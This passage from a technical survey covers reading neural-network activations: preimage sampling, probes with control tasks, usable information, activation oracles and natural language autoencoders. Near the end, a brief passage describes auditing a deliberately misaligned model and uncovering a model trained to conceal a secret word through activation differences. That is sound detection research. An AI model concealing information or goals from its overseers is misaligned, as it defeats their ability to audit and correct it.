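The samples at the colon also had roughly the same length as the original string. Longer strings tend to have higher counts, and later interventions confirmed that the network uses length as a rough cue alongside the exact count. The first round of interventions missed this because the strings in each pair differed in a single letter, so they were always the same length.

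### Names in GPT-2 Small

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on real text, using the unfinished sentences in which John gives somebody a drink and the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take part in it, and had inferred what each does from specially designed interventions. Huang and colleagues could therefore compare their readings with those inferences.

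They trained a decoder on 250,000 sentences of this kind. For head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), the matches at the word "to" all had the same correct answer, while the other name, the place and the object varied. For head 7.3, the names varied freely, but the repeated name always came first in the opening clause, as in the original sentence. This head encodes the order of the names but not the names themselves. Wang's group had separated names from order by building sets of sentences that altered one or the other, but here one can see the difference by reading the samples.

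The readings agreed with the earlier account for 23 heads and differed for three. Two of these, 0.1 and 0.10, attend from the second mention of a name to the first. Wang's group had guessed, without direct evidence, that they copy the position of the first mention. The matching inputs instead shared the name itself, so the new reading is an improvement. The third, head 5.9, seemed to encode almost nothing, probably because the input set was too narrow.

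Agreement on 23 heads is encouraging, but a blind comparison would be more convincing, because Huang and colleagues judged the samples by eye and already knew what the earlier work had found.

### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition network is a stronger test, because the readings led to a prediction about its mistakes. It has two layers with four heads each, writes the answer one digit at a time, and gets 98.01 percent of the sums in its test set right.

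At the equals sign, the network has to predict the first digit of the answer. In one example, the numbers have hundreds digits 6 and 8 and tens digits 1 and 6. For one head in the first layer, the matching sums all have 6 and 8 in the hundreds place, in either order, with any digits elsewhere. Two more heads encode one or both of the hundreds digits. The fourth encodes the tens digits approximately, so its matches have tens digits at or near 1 and 6. After the network adds the four outputs to its running total, the result retains only the two hundreds digits and whether the tens digits produce a carry.

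The ones digits are missing from this list. They affect the hundreds place only when the tens digits add up to 9, because a carry from the ones place then causes another from the tens. For example, 245 + 351 is 596, but 245 + 357 is 602. Huang and colleagues found no reliable way for the ones digits to affect the first digit of the answer, so the network should have trouble with exactly these sums.

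Every mistake the network made was on a sum whose tens digits add up to 9. Its accuracy on such sums in the test set was 80.06 percent, where guessing would give about 50, so some information about the ones digits must get through. The samples occasionally showed traces of it. One sum in ten has tens digits that add up to 9, so the 19.94 percent error rate on these sums accounts for the network's entire overall error rate of 1.99 percent.

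### The same example in bits

Because the input set is small and every sum is equally likely, we can convert each of these readings into bits by counting the sums that remain possible and taking minus the base-2 logarithm of their share of all sums. Fixing a number's hundreds digit leaves 100 possible numbers, so fixing both hundreds digits leaves 100 × 100 = 10,000 sums. If we don't know which digit belongs to which number, 20,000 sums remain.

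| What is known about the sum | Sums that remain | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| hundreds digits are 6 and 8, in that order | 10,000 | 6.34 |
| hundreds digits are 6 and 8, in either order | 20,000 | 5.34 |
| the same, and the tens digits produce no carry | 11,000 | 6.20 |
| hundreds digits add up to 14 | 50,000 | 4.02 |
| the answer begins with 1 | 489,600 | 0.73 |

Discarding the order removes exactly one bit of information, since it doubles the number of possible inputs. Keeping only the total of 14 would remove another 1.32 bits, because 5 and 9, 7 and 7, and 9 and 5 would then be possible too. Addition requires only the total, so a head that encodes 6 and 8 in either order still keeps 1.32 bits that the task doesn't need.

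The last row shows that the prediction requires little information. If the hundreds digits add up to 14, the answer has four digits and begins with 1, whatever the other digits are. The activation therefore contains several times as much information as the first digit of the answer.

In these figures, each reading is treated as a class with exact boundaries. With a tolerance ε, the boundaries become approximate, as with the head whose matches had tens digits of "1, 6 or nearby", so it is more accurate to count the sums within ε.

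Huang and colleagues found that the network stores just the total of the tens digits only when they add up to 9, although storing totals alone is the efficient way to add. They examined a head in the second layer for the sum 920 + 878, whose tens digits are 2 and 7. The closest matches had the same tens digits, but 966 + 831, 935 + 864 and 911 + 884 were also within 0.07, and their tens digits are different pairs that add up to 9. A total of 9 carries 3.32 bits, compared with 5.64 for two particular tens digits in either order.

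These are also the sums for which the ones digits matter. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network represents them alike because they all need the same special treatment. They did not test this explanation, and they found intermediate cases, such as a site whose matches had either 2 and 8 or 3 and 7 as their hundreds digits. But the finding shows an advantage of reading the inputs over training a probe to predict the total. The probe would have succeeded whether the network stored the total or the separate digits, since the total can be computed from the digits.

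### Reading the samples

Finding what a list of sums has in common is easy for one activation but tedious for hundreds. Huang and colleagues gave samples from the addition network to a language model, Claude 3, which identified the main information in almost all cases but made some mistakes.

They also tried highlighting the relevant tokens automatically, by measuring how much more likely the decoder was to generate each token when it received the real activation instead of a blank one. This can mislead, because it shows where the information helped the decoder, which need not be where the network got it. For example, when the activation encoded the first digit of the answer to a sum, the highlighting fell on the second number being added. The decoder writes from left to right, so once it has written the first number, information about the answer helps it predict the second. It can then compute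 the answer from the two numbers without the activation.

The method needs more compute for larger networks. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues used a pretrained decoder with 24 layers and applied it to only 25 of the model's attention heads, because each additional site makes the decoder harder to train.

### Weighting inputs by distance

With a fixed tolerance of 0.1, an input at distance 0.099 counts fully and one at 0.101 does not count at all. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, replace this cut-off with weights that fall gradually. They give each input x the probability

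P(x; ẑ) ∝ k(d(z(x), ẑ))

where ẑ is the activation under study, z(x) is the activation that x produces, d is the distance between them, and k is a function that decreases with distance. They mostly use a Gaussian, k(d) = exp(−d²/2ε²). If ε is 0.1, an input at distance 0.05 gets 88 percent of the weight of an exact match, one at 0.1 gets 61 percent, and one at 0.2 gets 14 percent. A function that is 1 up to ε and 0 beyond it would give the ε-preimage again.

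To sample from this distribution, they also train a generator to reproduce inputs from activations, adding noise during training as well as sampling. They found that without noise in training, the generator tended to memorize which input belonged to which activation. With it, the generator receives an activation that has been moved a random distance and has to infer which input it came from. Any input with a nearby activation is a possible answer, and closer ones are more likely. If the noise follows the same curve as k, the best guesses are distributed exactly as the formula requires. Cosine distance ignores length and would allow noise of unlimited size along one direction, so they keep the length within 10 percent of the original.

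The generator is built on GPT-2 Small, regardless of which network is being studied. Luo and colleagues first train it on sentences from the task, then freeze it and train only added layers that feed in the activation. Since the frozen part has already been trained to produce such sentences, the added layers only have to learn what difference the activation makes.

They compared their generator with Huang and colleagues' decoder on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using a hard cut-off for both. The share of samples they had to reject fell from 10.2 to 3.5 percent on average, and from 60.5 to 31.7 percent for the worst head.

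A lower rejection rate reduces the compute needed for sampling, which matters for large models. But it does not show that the samples cover the preimage any better, because a generator that always returned the original input would never have a sample rejected. The rejection rate measures only whether the samples are correct, so someone comparing two generators would also want to know how varied their accepted samples are.

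### The feature consistency rate

Luo and colleagues also replace some of the judgement by eye with a number. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a function f that gives each input a label, such as the name of the person who receives the drink. The feature consistency rate is how often a sampled input has the same label as the original:

FCR(f) = E over (x̂, ẑ) of E over x ~ P(x; ẑ) of 1[f(x) = f(x̂)]

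Here x̂ is an original input, ẑ is its activation, E denotes an average, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A rate of 1 means every sampled input had the same label as its original.

The rate at which labels agree should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If an activation encodes nothing about f, the sampled inputs have the same mix of labels as the whole input set, and the chance that two labels agree is the sum of the squared label frequencies. With six equally common labels, this is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. With two labels, one of which applies to 90 percent of inputs, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so an agreement rate of 82 percent would be no evidence that the activation encodes anything about f.

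A rate well above chance shows that the matching inputs share the label. The definition also requires that inputs that share the label match, and the rate doesn't show this. An activation that encoded the entire sentence would score 100 percent for the recipient's name and for every other property of the sentence. To show that an activation encodes the name and little else, we also need either a low rate for other properties or sentences with the same name but different wording that have similar activations.

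On the sentences about names, heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10 had the highest rates for the correct answer. Wang's group had identified these five as the heads that copy the correct name, raising or lowering its probability. The repeated name had high rates in earlier layers, at heads such as 7.9 and 8.10. Luo and colleagues chose the two properties in advance and computed the rates automatically, so their results support the earlier account more firmly than a comparison by eye would.

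In the samples for head 9.3, the names varied but the object stayed the same, so sentences about a drink matched other sentences about a drink. This was surprising because the object has no bearing on who receives it. Someone checking only the two names would have missed the pattern, which is a good reason to read the samples even when the hypothesis is already fixed.

### When a translation task appears

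Luo and colleagues then studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four word pairs as examples of a translation, followed by a new word to translate. The six translation directions were from English to French, Italian or Spanish, and from each of those languages to English. They measured the feature consistency rate for the direction and for the new word, using the output of each attention layer at the last position in the prompt.

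Neither the direction nor the new word was consistently present in about the first 13 layers. The direction became clearly detectable at around layer 13, and the new word at around layer 16. The two curves start at different heights because of chance accuracy, not a difference in content. Guessing is right 1/6 of the time for the direction but almost never for the word, because there are thousands of possible words.

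This order would explain an earlier result known as task vectors. Researchers had found that if they copied an activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt containing only a new word, the model would translate the new word, but this worked only for a narrow range of layers. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it worked from layers 13 to 15, where the attention outputs contain the direction but not yet the word. Beyond layer 16, the model increasingly translated the word in the original prompt instead, as expected if the copied activation now included that word.

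The two measurements agree, which makes this explanation plausible. But the rates describe only what attention adds at the last position, so the first 13 layers may still contain some trace of the task. The model could work out the translation direction at the positions of the examples and then move the result to the last position.

### Searching stored text instead of generating it

A simpler way to find matches is to store many activations with the texts that produced them and look up the nearest ones. Two members of Huang's group, Huang and Hahn (2025), later did this in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They stored about 1.18 million activations per site from GPT-2 Small and counted a text as a match if its activation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the one being examined.

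They studied the running total between layers, which contains so much about the text that the texts with the closest activations tend to be near-copies of it. To get readable results, they rotated the activation's coordinates and cut them into blocks, choosing the rotation that brought each activation's nearest neighbour within a block as close as possible.

If a block encodes a single variable, such as the previous word, many of its activations should share the same value and bunch together. A block that mixes the previous word with the topic has a separate value for every combination, so its activations should be more spread out. A good division should therefore have small distances within its blocks.

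For the word "a" in a passage about software licences, the matches in one block shared the word "a", and those in another shared the previous word, "under". In a third block, the matches all came from around position 118 in their texts, and in a fourth they were all about licences or permission. A single activation encodes all four properties, but matching on the whole activation would not have separated them.

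Huang and Hahn point out that the stored texts limit what can appear in a preimage. They had 2,000 sequences of general text and 2,000 sentences built from templates. When the previous two words were "copyrighted work", they had to lower the threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches, and these contained one word or the other. They think the block encodes both words, and they are probably right. But the lack of a closer match may only mean that no stored text contained the phrase, whereas a decoder could have generated text that did.

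*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reduces this problem by combining stored texts with new ones. In its system, a language model receives an activation without the text that produced it. The model searches a database for the nearest stored activations, forms a hypothesis, and tests it by writing new texts and obtaining their activations. The search returns a set number of neighbours however far away they are, so the distances still need checking. The system can also filter out punctuation and function words, whose activations cluster so tightly that they crowd out more informative matches.

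Language models can also search for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses one to test explanations of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many learned components, only a few of which are active at once. The language model is given text that strongly activates a feature and proposes an explanation, for example that the feature responds to reasoning. It then tries to write text that contains no reasoning but still activates the feature, and to rephrase the original reasoning so that the feature stays inactive. These are the two ways to refute a reading of an activation, and the researchers run each candidate through the network to see whether it succeeds.

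### How readings go wrong

Some methods return a single input, so they almost inevitably miss groups of matching inputs. For images, a common approach starts from an initial picture and adjusts it until its activation matches the target activation. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) notes that when many inputs match, the one this search finds depends on the starting point, the penalties that keep the image smooth, and assumptions about what images look like. Any feature of the result might come from these choices. It helps to repeat the search from different starting points and look for what stays the same, but if every run uses the same penalties, the results may share features that the activation does not encode.

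A reconstruction's resemblance to the original text measures how much the reconstructing network can recover, which is a lower limit on what the activation encodes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a network to reconstruct a text of up to 64 tokens from its last-token activation. They reward it for preserving the original's main idea, details, names and numbers, but they do not check whether the reconstruction produces a matching activation in the original network. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a separate model that saw only the reconstruction scored about 0.62 out of 1 on questions about the text. The missing information was very probably in the activation, since different prompts almost never produce the same activation, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a failed reconstruction may be due to the network that produced it.

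A narrow set of inputs hides whatever they all have in common, as with head 5.9, and can also make a reading too general. If every sentence in the set names exactly two people, an activation that encodes "the second person named" looks the same as one that encodes "the last person named". The decoder has only learned to write sentences with two names, so its samples can't separate these readings. Someone would have to add sentences with three names to the set to tell them apart.

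The choice of distance measure can hide information even when the inputs are varied. In one block that Huang and Hahn studied, all the activations pointed in nearly the same direction, so under cosine similarity every text matched every other and the block seemed to encode nothing. But the activations ranged in length from about 10 to 50, and because cosine similarity ignores length, the search could not detect any information the lengths carried.

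Long texts are the main practical obstacle. Luo and colleagues report that their method works reliably only on inputs of tens of tokens, because the set of possible inputs becomes too complex for the generator to learn. Searching stored text avoids this problem, but the reader still has to notice what the matches share. In one block, the matches for the word "water" had different current words and no obvious connection. Huang and Hahn had to check the entire preceding text to see that each match, like the original, repeated its current word many times. They tried scoring tokens automatically to highlight the relevant ones, but the scores tended to concentrate on the most recent token, and they advise using them with caution. A shared property of this kind would be very easy to miss in a text of several thousand tokens.

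## Comparing the reading with probes and with models that describe activations

The usual way to find out what an activation encodes is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property of the input from the activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information about properties such as word class or sentence length. Probes and preimages are closely related, and the relation is easy to prove for exact preimages.

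### Training and scoring a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech. They ran about 40,000 English sentences through ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. Each word also had a label, one of 45 tags such as singular noun. For a word's vector h, their simplest probe computes

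softmax(Ah + b)

The probe multiplies h by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and turns the 45 results into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct tags as probable as possible and leaves ELMo unchanged. This probe is linear; larger probes have one or more hidden layers.

One score for the probe is its accuracy, which is how often its most probable tag is correct on sentences not used to train it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 percent. Another score is cross-entropy, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. It measures, in bits, how uncertain we still are about the tag after seeing the probe's output.

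### When a probe can succeed

Let f(x) be the activation for input x, and p(x) the property of interest. A probe g recovers the property without error if g(f(x)) = p(x) for every input x. Such a g exists if and only if p has the same value for all inputs that share an activation.

Suppose that g exists and that x and x′ produce the same activation. Then p(x) = g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) = p(x′), so p is constant on every preimage. Conversely, suppose that p is constant on every preimage. For each activation z that occurs, let g(z) be the value of p on the preimage of z. This value is unique, so g is well defined, and g(f(x)) = p(x) for every input x. However, g may be an enormous lookup table, because the proof doesn't guarantee that it is simple or easy to learn.

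If two inputs differ in a property but produce the same activation, no probe of that activation can get the property right for both. For example, no probe can always determine the sign of y from the linear unit's output, 3x + 4y, because (1, 1) and (5, −2) both give 7.

A failed probe is much weaker evidence. Whether 3x + 4y lies between 6 and 8 is constant on every preimage, so some function recovers it from the output. But a linear probe with two labels fails because it can only divide the number line at one point. A perfect score on a test set shows only that no two test inputs with different labels share an activation; other inputs might.

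Preimages also determine the best accuracy any probe could reach, which comes from guessing the most common label in each class. For example, if a function sorts five equally likely values into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, the best probe for whether the value is odd is right three times in five, no better than always answering "odd". The output still carries 0.02 bits of information about oddness, because two thirds of the first class is odd but only half of the second. This small difference would lower the best achievable cross-entropy without changing the best accuracy.

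### What injectivity does to probes

Different prompts to a language model almost never share a last-token state, so every property of the prompt is constant on every preimage, and some function of the state recovers it. This includes arbitrary properties, such as whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime.

Hewitt and Liang had noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this for BERT, a language model that reads a sentence in both directions. They assumed that BERT never computes the same vector for two different words in context. Processing cannot add information, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less, because under this assumption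 the sentence can be computed from the vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs get different vectors, and called this assumption mild because randomly drawn vectors would never coincide. BERT's vectors are not drawn at random, and the later injectivity theorem covers only models that read from left to right, but the assumption is still very plausible. They concluded from it that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation. A probe's success is therefore informative about the representation only if we limit which probes are allowed.

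### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang addressed this by measuring how much a probe can learn by memorizing. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. They called predicting these tags a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

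| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so the larger probe's high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

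Under the preimage definition, an activation that encodes a word also encodes the word's random tag, because the tag is constant on every preimage that doesn't mix words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its probe, which adapts a language model with a trained prompt, reached 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would be the worst probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Pimentel and colleagues add that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorizing.

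I think control tasks are most convincing when they rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B's states and 0.284 on those of Llama 3.1 8B, so they must have used information besides position.

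### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite lesson about probe size. They argued that to measure how much information the activation contains, one should use the best probe available. A probe's cross-entropy equals the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known, plus a penalty for the probe's errors. The penalty is never negative, so subtracting the cross-entropy from the initial uncertainty gives a lower limit on the information, and a better probe raises that limit.

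Their own results show that such estimates can fall far below the truth. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, which are the same for a word in every context. In Basque, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits and fastText's left only 0.29. But if BERT's vectors identify the word, they must hold at least as much information as fastText's, because one could look up the fastText vector from the word. The probes had too little data to extract all of that information. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of how easy information is to extract.

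Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without X. If V contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be far lower. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it.

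Suppose an activation consists of two bits, and the property is whether they are equal. If all four combinations are equally likely, the activation carries one bit of information about the property. But the best linear probe, judged by cross-entropy, always assigns a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A later layer that computed whether the bits were equal would raise it to one bit. Layers can increase usable information even though they can never increase total information, and this is much of what they are for. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between total and usable information for highly nonlinear encodings.

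Other researchers have refined the measurement. *Conditional probing* (2021) compares a probe given only a baseline, such as the word itself, with one given both the baseline and the activation. The difference in their performance measures what the activation adds. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse.

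### Limiting the probe or setting a tolerance

A limit on the probe and a tolerance ε both address the problem that an injective activation encodes everything. They discard different things, though, and neither is stricter than the other:

| Activations | With ε = 0.1 | With a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| John gives 0, Mary gives 0.001 | the names merge | the names are separable |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) have one label, (0, 1) and (1, 0) the other | all four remain distinct | at most three of the four are right |

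A tolerance discards small differences, whatever their form. A linear probe can detect a tiny difference by using large weights, but it misses large differences arranged in a pattern that a linear function can't read. For example, the tolerance merged every input at the plus sign in the addition network, but a linear probe might well have read a number's first digits there.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, brings the two approaches closer together. If a probe's score can change by at most L per unit of distance, two activations within ε of each other get scores that differ by at most Lε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the scores differ by at most 0.5, so the probe can't separate the activations if their labels require scores at least 1 apart. Hewitt and Liang found that the right amount of weight decay made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Weight decay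 also makes the result depend on the scale of the coordinates, as a tolerance does, whereas stretching an axis doesn't affect what an unrestricted linear probe can achieve.

The two methods also suit different stages of an investigation. A probe requires researchers to name a property in advance, and Huang and colleagues note that supervised probing becomes impractical when the property has very many possible values. Reading a preimage can suggest a property that nobody thought to test, and it shows which properties vary freely. Once researchers have a hypothesis, a probe is usually the better tool, because it produces a score over thousands of inputs and works on long texts, where generating matches is difficult. Neither method shows that the network uses the property. Showing that requires an intervention.

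### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods give an activation to a language model, here called the verbalizer, and have it write about what the activation contains. The network that produced the activation is called the target.

Patchscopes needs no training. It copies an activation from the target model into another run of the same model on a different prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about a city, which the model then completes. LatentQA trains the verbalizer, the model that describes activations, on questions and answers about activations.

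Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training to about a million examples, which included yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting the words before or after the activation's position. They insert an activation v by adding it to the verbalizer's own state h at a placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, so it stays the same when v is multiplied by ten. Activation oracles therefore cannot report any information carried by an activation's length, which cosine distance also ignores.

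In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer to describe an activation and a second model to reconstruct the activation from the description. They reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so they do not need questions and answers about activations. These natural language autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, which they had scaled to equal length.

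This resembles Huang and colleagues' check on their decoder's samples, but it is weaker because it tests the description with a second trained model instead of the original network. The two models can learn to use descriptions that are untrue but still allow activations to be reconstructed. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started the training from entirely implausible descriptions. The resulting system reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

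Even with ordinary training, the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. We would expect this if the activation encodes the theme and the verbalizer fills in the rest. Comparing several samples helps for the same reason. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed. Precision rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. Agreement can't rule out a mistake that the oracle makes consistently. *When activation oracles learn not to read* also reports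 that an oracle can fail to name a concept that a linear probe still finds.

### Does the description go beyond the input?

A verbalizer could answer a question about an activation by working out what the input was and then using its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. It compares Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with the same language model given only the input text and the question.

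On Llama 3, the trained verbalizer and the model that saw only the text both averaged 0.64. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it counted as correct if any of its outputs, one per verbalizer layer, contained the answer. On Ministral, the text-only model scored 0.68, the trained verbalizer 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contained enough of the text to explain these scores. They trained another copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. They then gave an ordinary Llama 3 the reconstructed text without the activations.

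| Question | Trained verbalizer | Input text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The reconstructions also average 0.64. The trained verbalizer did better on the two questions about athletes, but it may not have read more from the activations. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favoured a model trained to answer briefly.

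The reconstructions were poorer when they were made from a single token's activation. Li and colleagues used a smaller model, T5-Base, to reconstruct the text. They beat Patchscopes on three of the questions but did much worse on the others, so the input explains only part of Patchscopes' performance.

These results show that the verbalizer could have scored about as well by reconstructing the input internally, so the benchmark provides no evidence that it does anything more. They do not prove that it actually reconstructs the input.

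For a harder test, Li and colleagues invented people and taught the target model facts about them, such as their favourite food, which the verbalizer had not learned. The input contained only a name. When the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names, the trained verbalizer identified the country 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it scored between 0 and 8 percent on all six attributes, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero. That last version may be too severe, since a verbalizer is unlikely to name a food it has never encountered, but the shuffled version used ordinary foods and sports.

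They also trained a verbalizer on facts about people who were unknown to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have reported none of these facts, but this one averaged 0.27 across the six attributes. In a similar test where the target did have the facts, the average was 0.24. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would account for some of both scores, but whether the target had the facts made no visible difference.

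### Evidence that some descriptions do

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, using activation oracles whose training had not included the people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with their full training, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35 percent. Neither the name in the input nor the oracle's own knowledge could supply these answers, so the oracles did get some of the target's knowledge from its activations, though not much.

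The problem remains serious in practice. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to oracles paraphrasing text near the activation. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* studies a system much like a natural language autoencoder and describes its outputs as mostly guesses about the surrounding context. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle on questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. This and other changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but the oracle still often invented details.

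Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of a deliberately misaligned model's activations sometimes named a fictitious Oxford study from its training, even on generic prompts. But they had built the verbalizer from a copy of that model, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than from the activation. The descriptions therefore don't establish that the activation encoded the study. This may not matter for an audit, because the suspect model learned about the study either way.

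Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoid both explanations. They run the same prompt through a model and through a version of it trained to conceal a secret word, subtract one activation from the other, and use a verbalizer built for the original model to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested, even though the prompt was identical in both runs and the verbalizer was never trained on the secret word.

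### What a set of inputs cannot show

A preimage is a set of inputs, so a reader can infer what the network has added only from which inputs are grouped together. Suppose a network reads the name of a country and works out its currency. If an activation kept only the currency, the preimage for France would also contain Germany and Italy, and a reader who knew about the euro could recognize what they share. But Japan alone uses the yen, so the preimage for Japan would contain only Japan, whether the activation encoded the country, the currency or both.

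Activations in language models usually distinguish individual countries as well, which hides the grouping by currency even for France. At a small tolerance ε, France matches only itself. As ε grows, other euro countries might match France before non-euro countries do, but they are also mostly neighbours with a shared history, so the activation might be grouping them for that reason.

A probe can do better here, because when the model works out the currency, the currency may become easier to extract even though no information about the input is added. The probe must be kept from memorizing which country uses which currency, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. One could train it on France, Germany and many other countries and then test it on Italy. The training set should include Sweden and Switzerland, which don't use the euro, or the probe might just learn to recognize Europe. No such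 test works for Japan, since a probe that was never trained on the label "yen" could not predict it.

A verbalizer could name the yen, but it probably learned Japan's currency in its own training, so its answer may not come from the activation. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers. One could train the target to answer that Japan uses the peso, give the target's activation to the verbalizer, and ask about the currency. If the verbalizer normally answers "yen" but now answers "peso", the activation must have changed its answer.

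## Testing whether the network uses the distinction

Preimages, probes and verbalizers are ways to study what information about an input an activation contains. They do not establish that the rest of the network uses that information. To test that, we have to group the activations as well as the inputs.

### Two ways of grouping

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that makes the difference easy to see. The network takes four numbers, which we can restrict to 0 and 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. It outputs yes for 0, 0, 1, 1 because the numbers match in both pairs, and for 0, 1, 1, 0 because they differ in both pairs. It outputs no for 0, 0, 0, 1 because they match only in the first pair.

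Two rectified units process the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero.

| First pair | Activation of the two units | Effect on the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 or 1, 1 | (0, 0) | same as for an equal pair |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | same as for an unequal pair |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | same as for an unequal pair |

Grouping the inputs by activation gives three classes, so the activation encodes whether the numbers are equal and, if they aren't, which is larger. But the next layer gives the two units identical weights and therefore responds only to their sum. Grouping the activations by their effect on the output puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same class, which shows that the network doesn't use the information about which number is larger.

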